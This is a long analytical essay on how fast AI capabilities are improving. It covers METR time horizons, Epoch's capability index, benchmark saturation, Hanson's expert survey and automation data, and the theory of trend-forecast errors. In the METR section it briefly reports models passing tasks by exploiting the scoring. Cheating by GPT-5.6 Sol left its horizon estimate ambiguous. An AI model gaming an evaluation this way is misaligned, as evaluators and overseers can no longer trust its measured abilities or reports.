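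p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. GPT-5's horizons on an earlier set of tasks were 137 minutes at 50% reliability and 26 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.83. On this curve, GPT-5 would have a 90% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

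METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish several times faster than people do. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The professionals timed on these tasks started without background knowledge, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project.

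The table gives the January 2026 estimates for some of the leading models of their time.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

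The growth rate depends heavily on where the trend line begins. METR published three doubling times with these estimates, and they imply very different yearly growth.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 1.29 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 7× | 1.94 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | 2.86 |

The fastest of these rates is also the least certain. METR gives no confidence interval for it, and on the earlier set of tasks the same period showed a doubling time of 109 days, or growth of about tenfold a year. Changing the tasks lowered the estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the growth between them look faster. There is no reason to think that doubling the horizon is worth as much as halving the price of a calculation, so it means little that the logarithmic rate of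 2.86 is nearly four times that of Nordhaus's fastest decade.

### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting (METR, 2026). The software had penalised steep curves, which raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

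After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but other reasonable ways of estimating it give very different figures. If METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public tasks in AI research. Better results on easy tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve fitted to success rate against task length became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter length.

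Errors in the task lengths add to the uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest estimates in a noisy set are likely to be too high, and correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%. In another post, METR (2026) warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

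These problems affect the horizon's estimated length more than its long-run growth rate. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 6.3-fold a year using the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and 5.3-fold using the 7-hour one. Over a single year, however, an error of that size could make growth appear to accelerate or hide a real acceleration.

METR added its last point, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. It put that model's horizon at at least 16 hours and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Cheating made the next measurement even harder to interpret. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and change the scores where necessary. In June, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating.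 The gap between those figures is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

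Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and still found the acceleration. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's line. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. Nobody knows whether human time will continue to predict difficulty for tasks beyond 30 hours.

These results all concern tasks that resemble software work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differ widely between fields, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

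### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the break of 2024

Epoch AI takes the opposite approach and gives up an understandable unit in order to use many more tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmarks into one scale with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

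Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models that were tested on both benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A steady rise in points means a model's odds of success on a typical benchmark grow exponentially, much as a chess player's odds of winning do when their rating rises steadily.

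Epoch AI examined 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and 17 of them set a new record. Two lines that meet in April 2024 fit the records better than a single straight line. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, about 90% faster. The second rate is close to the 14 points a year found in later data. The size of the change is uncertain because there are so few records, and the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra line.

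Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the faster improvement, although the best-fitting break falls on 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview. Epoch AI's method accounts for some of this gap because it forces the two fitted lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in September as well as a steeper slope, the lines would meet before September, and a jump of three points would move the meeting point to April. But the best score had already risen from 126.6 in February 2024 to 132.3 in May, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, took the lead. The interval for the May score runs from 125 to 134, so the early rise may be noise.

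Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more directly whether reasoning models and other models follow different trends. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the early data and checked how well they predicted the following six months. On every measure except WeirdML, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

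This is good evidence that the change of method mattered, though it probably overstates the effect. Once reasoning models were ahead, developers had less reason to put their best work into models without reasoning, so the slower line does not show how fast AI would have improved if nobody had invented reasoning models. Several other changes came within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, and Epoch AI cannot separate their effects.

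WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

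Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines. The data are therefore not enough to distinguish a single step up to a faster constant rate from an ongoing acceleration, although the two lead to very different forecasts.

A near-doubling of the rate contradicts the constant-rate reading of Hanson's claim, at least for these measures and years. It is a smaller relative change than the one in 1985, when the price of computation began to fall more than three times as fast as in the decade before. This comparison is loose because it sets four years of data on an invented scale against decades of prices.

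### Why single benchmarks exaggerate jumps

The ECI formula also explains why scores on individual benchmarks seem to jump. Suppose the ECI frontier rises by 14 points every year. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, scores take about three years to climb from 10% to 90%. On one with a slope of 0.4, which might contain many tasks of similar difficulty, the same climb takes about nine months. This faster climb can look like a breakthrough even though the frontier is rising at the same rate.

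Whether progress on ARC-AGI-3 sped up during 2026 depends on how it is measured. The benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The gain rose from about 7 percentage points a month in the first period to 24 in the second. If the scores are treated as success rates, however, the odds of success doubled about every three weeks in both periods, so progress was very fast but did not speed up.

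The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included features designed by OpenAI. The difference between that score and the one from March reflects both an improvement in the model and a change of harness.

According to the technology site QbitAI, scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the set saturated. In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty questions may have caused some of the early failures. The corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise, but they make its exact size hard to interpret.

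Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that AI systems solved 4.4% of the programming problems in SWE-bench in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Part of this pattern comes from how people choose benchmarks. Designers want tests that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark start low. Once scores approach the maximum, researchers stop using the benchmark and build a harder one. Someone who follows only the newest tests will see one steep rise after another, even if the underlying rate of improvement never changes. Faulty questions are also common. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, rated three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the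 other four.

### A possible second acceleration

In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI. This is the newest record, and it is well above what the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Astra had scored 167 in September. The best score rose at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra, and at about 19 from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, but one model is not enough to establish a new rate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index, so scores from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

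Stronger evidence of an acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found mainly that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, mostly after the break that Epoch AI found. If both accelerations are real and can be combined across two different indexes, the rate has risen about 3.5-fold since early 2024. That increase, in less than three years, would equal the largest change between decades in Nordhaus's data since 1945.

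There are good reasons to doubt that figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. A company can also improve faster than the frontier for a while by catching up with its rivals. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds two of METR's own caveats: the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better. Outsiders cannot examine this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

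The result also depends on unreleased models. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If companies now hold back their best models for longer, data from public releases will understate recent progress and may show a false jump when the delayed models come out.

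The two indexes may also disagree because they measure different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and more long tasks that a model carries out by itself, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, progress may have sped up more in programming than in AI generally.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, on real research work rather than benchmarks, the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each group of tasks is placed at its geometric midpoint, fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This calculation is rough because each curve has only two points,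 but it suggests a doubling time of about five months. The horizon is far shorter than the 12 hours METR found for Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks in early 2026, but the growth rate is within the range of METR's estimates since 2019.

Better measurements will need harder tasks, which are slow and expensive to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In December, thezvi's *AI #197* reported that OpenAI had suggested a measure that needs no tasks, the perplexity of its models after pretraining. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that a model's predictions leave open, so lower is better. Researchers could calculate it for old and new models on the same text, without timing any people. But it would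 miss improvements from later training, including the reinforcement learning that coincided with the 2024 acceleration.

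## Researchers' reports and the automation of jobs

Hanson bases his own case for slow, steady progress on what AI researchers told him about how far their fields had come towards human ability, and on his study of how far machines had taken over people's work. The researchers' answers are weak evidence about the future rate of progress. The record on jobs is stronger evidence, but jobs can be automated gradually even while AI improves quickly.

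### How far researchers thought they had come

After a 2012 conference on probabilistic AI, Hanson guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from its abilities twenty years earlier to human abilities. He had noticed no acceleration. Other researchers there with twenty years' experience roughly agreed, and until 2017 Hanson put the same question to experts he met at workshops and talks, about 15 people in all. He asked them to judge their field as people had defined it twenty years before, because in hindsight anyone can redefine a field to fit whatever went well.

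If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and continues at that rate, the whole distance takes 20/f years. An answer of 10% gives 200 years and an answer of 5% gives 400, including the twenty already past. Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries comes from this calculation. The table applies it to some of the individual answers.

| Field | Respondent | Covered in twenty years | Implied year of human-level ability |
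|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | after 3990 |

Because the answers vary so much, any summary figure depends heavily on which fields Hanson happened to ask about. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median of 372 years from 2020. A single answer of 5% in 2012 gives the same figure, since progress at that rate would take 400 years in total, of which twenty had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020.

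AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) states that only one respondent saw progress accelerate, but its own table lists four. The statement probably dates from 2014, when only one respondent had reported acceleration. The other three answered in 2015 and 2016 and placed the acceleration within the previous two to five years, shortly after researchers took up deep learning and training compute began to double every six months.

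### A larger survey with a much shorter answer

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. It used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out people who said their field had already reached human level. The median was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure in Hanson's survey, and 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating. Much of the gap between the surveys is associated with experience, since Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field.

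| Respondents | Answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 |

Acceleration alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five. A researcher who was there throughout has seen 15% in twenty years and, at that rate, expects the remaining 85% to take another 113 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen 10% in five years and expects it to take another 43, though both have observed the field's progress accurately. AI Impacts also considers the possibility that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

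Experience doesn't explain the rest of the gap, from 142 years to 372. Those two samples are tiny and cover different subjects. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey gave as their field.

### What the extrapolation assumes

There is no agreed unit for measuring how far a field has progressed towards human ability. Suppose a field's ability has to grow from 1 to 1,024 and doubles every four years. After twenty years it stands at 32. A researcher who measures progress in plain units would report 3% of the distance and extrapolate to another 640 years. Counting doublings instead gives 50%, which correctly implies another twenty years. Hanson's question did not specify a scale, so one respondent's 5% may not mean the same as another's.

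The calculation also assumes a constant rate of progress, but falling computing costs supported that rate. At Nordhaus's average, computation became about 8,000 times cheaper in twenty years. If each further 5% needs another such gain, then 372 years of progress would need computation to become about 10⁷³ times cheaper, which is physically impossible. Either progress would stop long before human level, or the later percentages must need smaller gains in computation than the early ones. A defender of the estimate could reply that computation was never the obstacle in these fields, but the success of ever larger training runs makes that hard to believe, at least for language.

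The percentages may depend on growth in computation rather than on time. Before 2010, training compute doubled about eleven times in twenty years. At its recent fivefold growth a year, eleven doublings take about five years, so 5 to 10% every twenty years would become 5 to 10% every five. The estimate of two to four centuries would then shrink to between 50 and 100 years. This is not a forecast, because training compute cannot grow this fast for anywhere near 50 years, but it shows how much the estimate depends on how much compute grew during the respondents' twenty years.

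Experts can compare today's AI systems with those of twenty years ago, but they can only guess how much progress remains before human-level AI. The guesses in the 2016 survey are inconsistent. People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied 32 years, while people who answered for a narrow field implied 44. If human-level machine learning would include human-level ability in each narrow field, the first figure should be at least as large as the second. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed to a larger mismatch. Researchers who gave a date for human-level AI typically put it thirty or forty years away, even though Hanson's respondents reported progress that implied centuries.

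AI Impacts had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. This assumption treats progress in each field as independent, but a single method can advance several fields at once, as the Transformer did.

So far, the prediction has failed most clearly in language. At Cardie's rate, the field should have covered another 13 percentage points between 2013 and 2026. In that time, the field went from programs that struggled with deeper questions to models that take instructions in ordinary prose and complete software tasks that take professionals hours. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was of a system that wrote sentences describing short videos, and human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true. Commercial models now routinely describe such videos.

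The survey's answers about robotics have held up better. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* notes that it is unclear whether robots are improving along an exponential like METR's, so the survey may have been roughly right about some fields. Its respondents also saw that language was advancing faster than most fields, and Kautz had noticed it accelerating, but extrapolating even Cardie's answer badly underestimated later progress.

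### Two decades of automation

Hanson has long held that automation spreads at a slow, methodical pace. Econlib (2011) quotes him saying so, and adds that the bottom of an S-curve can look like a straight line for quite a while. Writing in Reason, Hanson applied the past-range reading to jobs, asking why automation's effects on workers should not stay roughly within the range of variation already seen.

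In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for signs of a break in the pattern of job automation. They used 1,505 expert reports from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation accounted for about 15% of the variation in automation levels. The 25 most predictive job features in O*NET accounted for about 55%.

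The strongest predictor among these features was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the job. Repeating the same tasks also predicted automation, while creative thinking predicted a lack of it. If deep learning had begun to automate a new kind of work, other features should have started to predict automation, but they did not. Jobs whose automation increased showed no consistent change in pay or employment.

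The average reported level of automation did not change significantly over the twenty years, which is surprising because offices went online in that period. Hanson concedes in a summary of the paper, *Automation*, that the experts' standards may have drifted. An office that counted as highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary by 2019, so automation could have risen greatly without raising the reported level. The paper's results hint at this, since the reported level stayed flat even though jobs had become suitable enough for automation to raise it by about a third of a standard deviation. Drift matters less for the finding about which jobs machines take over, since it would affect all jobs in a given year.

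The data end three years before ChatGPT. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data made little difference to the results. This is weak evidence about the first language models, because the original data contain fewer than two reports per job over twenty years, and a new technology would take time to show up in data that sparse.

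### Firms' use of AI since 2023

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and since September 2023 has asked whether they use AI. According to Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, the share that used it to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, and the share was about 18% by the end of the year. The new wording therefore raised the share by more than it had grown in the previous twenty months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share between 17% and 20% from December to May.

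Other sources give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with one of workers and one of executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds data from Ramp, a business payments company. A chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows the newest Census figures for large firms.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
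|---|---|---|---|
| All firms that use AI in any function | May 2026 | 20% | Census Bureau |
| Firms with 250 or more staff that do so | October 2026 | 41% | Willison |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |

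The Census figure is low mainly because most firms are tiny and large firms use AI more. Firms with 250 or more staff make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. So no single estimate of the level of adoption is correct, and only changes within one series can show how fast adoption is changing.

Growth in the Census series has been steady at best. The old measure rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, though it slowed in the spring. After a survey that November, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described adoption as flatlining. Use has since risen, and the share of the largest firms using AI went from 37% in May 2026 to about 41% in October. This is much slower than the growth of METR's time horizon, which doubles every few months.

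### Effects on jobs and output

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year.

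In the August 2026 update of Stanford's "Canaries" study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Averages like Scholl and Hanson's could easily miss an effect confined to the youngest workers. But AI may not account for the whole gap. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that different measures of exposure classify different jobs as exposed, and a hiring slump with other causes could hit the same occupations.

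AI should have changed output first in programming. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could explain most of that loss. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.33/2.8 + 0.67 = 0.79 of the old time, and releases rise by 27%. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 50%. Coding ability could then keep doubling with little effect on output until AI also sped up the other two-thirds of the work.

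### Why adoption can lag behind capability

In *Automation As Colonization Wave*, Hanson proposes a reason for the delay, comparing automation to settlers who mostly clear land next to land already cleared. A task is easier to automate once machines do the tasks around it, because its inputs then arrive in a standard form and its surroundings are more controlled. Automation based on an old technology can therefore keep spreading for decades.

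This would explain the stable predictors in his data, but it weakens the inference from steady automation to steady progress in AI. If long delays determine when machines take over jobs, the jobs they took over in 2015 mostly reflect much earlier technology, and a sudden improvement in AI would barely show in the data at first.

Cost delays adoption too. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* warns against confusing what AI can do with what it is worth paying AI to do. A firm has to check the output, train its staff and change its procedures, and a better model does not reduce all of these costs. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of graduates of a Goldman Sachs business programme, an unrepresentative group. Only 18% of those who used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

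Adoption figures based on a yes-or-no question can also miss growth in use. A firm counts as one adopter whether it buys a single chatbot subscription or runs thousands of automated coding sessions a day. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. Such use would barely change the adoption figures.

Stable employment is similarly ambiguous. Past technologies automated only part of what people can do, and workers moved to the rest. Employment could remain stable in the same way as long as there is enough valuable work left for people, then fall quickly.

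Automation has so far stayed within its past range, as Hanson predicted, and his critics have often been too quick to expect mass unemployment. The data are much weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving, which his century-long forecast depends on. So far, they also fit the opposing view. As Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* observes, even Amodei's dramatic predictions begin with partial automation and fewer entry-level hires, and the disagreement is about what comes after that.

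## How large the errors of trend forecasts are

Hanson's date for human-level AI comes from extending a trend, as do many of the earlier dates others give. The likely error of such a forecast depends on how noisy the trend has been, how long the record is, and how far ahead the forecaster looks. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) combines these factors in a formula for the error and tests it on 53 technologies. The formula gives very wide ranges for records as short as AI's, and forecasts of AI made since 2025 have missed in both directions.

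### Why errors accumulate

Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (negative if the technology gets cheaper), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K.

The usual alternative to a random walk is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extend it. Suppose a product normally gets 10% cheaper every year, and a shortage leaves it 20% more expensive than expected. A forecaster with a fitted line expects the cost to drop back to the line. In a random walk, the cost keeps falling by 10% a year from the higher level, so it stays 20% above what was forecast before the shortage unless another shock cancels the difference. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

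To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and extend the average yearly change of the past m years. Future shocks are one source of error. Each year's shock has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, which gives K²τ. The forecaster also has only an estimate of μ. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and because the same mistake recurs every year, it is τ times as large after τ years and its variance is τ² times as large. The total is

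K²(τ + τ²/m).

The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Half of the variance then comes from not knowing the underlying rate, and half from future shocks. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the rate contributes more than the shocks do. The estimate of μ also depends only on the first and last costs in the record, so an unusual cost in either year changes the slope of the whole forecast.

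The forecaster also has to estimate K, which makes large errors more likely. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations to either side of the forecast when the record is long, and 2.8 when it contains five past changes.

### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. At each point in a technology's history, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast its later costs, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts for products as different as transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise to pool the errors across technologies.

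The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a better-than-average year tends to follow another one, so yearly shocks cancel out less often. In their model, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year. A θ of 0.63 reproduced the errors well at nearly all forecast distances, but estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, so autocorrelation may not be the whole explanation. A slowly drifting rate of improvement could produce similar errors.

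Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they extended the record used for each forecast from four yearly changes to 16, the most they could use without losing over two-thirds of the technologies. They found no significant tendency to forecast too much or too little progress up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, though fewer technologies had enough data to test this.

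Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. A straight line through the 53 cases gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement),

so a technology that improves at 0.05 a year typically has a K of about 0.06, and one that improves at 0.50 has a K of 0.40. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. In practice, it means that fast progress does not make a forecast precise. The direction is usually safe, but the amount is not.

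These results apply only to technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen at 0.13 a year, and crude oil. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which no forecaster had at the time. Forecasts of AI involve a similar selection. People extrapolate AI's progress partly because it has recently been fast, and some of that speed may have been luck.

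Forecasting from production (Wright's law) instead of time (the generalised Moore's law) does little to reduce the error. In the vast majority of cases in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the two methods missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either forecast is right.

### Ten years of transistors

Transistors had a μ of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. The median forecast is that they become e⁵, or about 148, times cheaper in ten years. The range around this forecast depends heavily on the length of the record.

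| Past yearly changes | 95% range, no autocorrelation | 95% range, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 26- to 840-fold | 14- to 1,500-fold |
| 5 | 4- to 5,700-fold | 1.3- to 17,000-fold |

The record Farmer and Lafond used has 37 yearly changes. The last column probably overstates the uncertainty for transistors, because their own estimated θ was only 0.19, and the formula with autocorrelation is only approximate for a record of five changes. Even so, with only five changes, the same median forecast is compatible with anything from almost no progress to progress a hundred times greater than expected.

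A long record does not guarantee a good forecast either. In the ten years after 1985, the price of computation fell 1,700-fold instead of the expected 38-fold. If the price was as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's line suggests for the earlier rate, the 95% range with autocorrelation ran only from about 2- to 670-fold. This was the most extreme of Nordhaus's decades, so a single miss does not discredit the method, but a 95% range leaves out the changes a forecaster would most like to know about.

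A forecaster in 2015 could instead have overestimated progress by extending Nordhaus's average rate of 0.45, which gives a 23-fold fall in the price of computation by 2022. On Coyle and Hampton's figures, the price fell only about 3.8-fold on GPUs and 1.2-fold on CPUs.

Most AI records are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top one. Epoch AI's series for the performance per dollar of AI chips covers three years and puts growth between 36% and 66% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would give a 22-fold gain and the higher rate a 160-fold gain. This range doesn't account for shocks or changes in the growth rate.

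### An AI forecast after one year

The first version of METR's time horizon series, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, so the trend implied a little over three hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until about March 2027.

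METR changed its measurements in between, but this does not explain the miss. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new set of tasks raised the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 56 minutes to 60. The March 2026 correction lowered the estimates for recent models, so the gap would have been larger without it. The forecast was also below the estimate on the old tasks alone. Extending their trend from 56 minutes gives about 137 minutes for November 2025, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289. That estimate's confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the forecast could still have been right at that point.

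The uncertainty in the 12-hour estimate is also too small to explain the gap between it and the forecast. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried eleven other ways of relating a model's success to the length of the task, and the reasonable ones gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. But even the estimate from private tasks alone, about seven hours, is more than twice the forecast.

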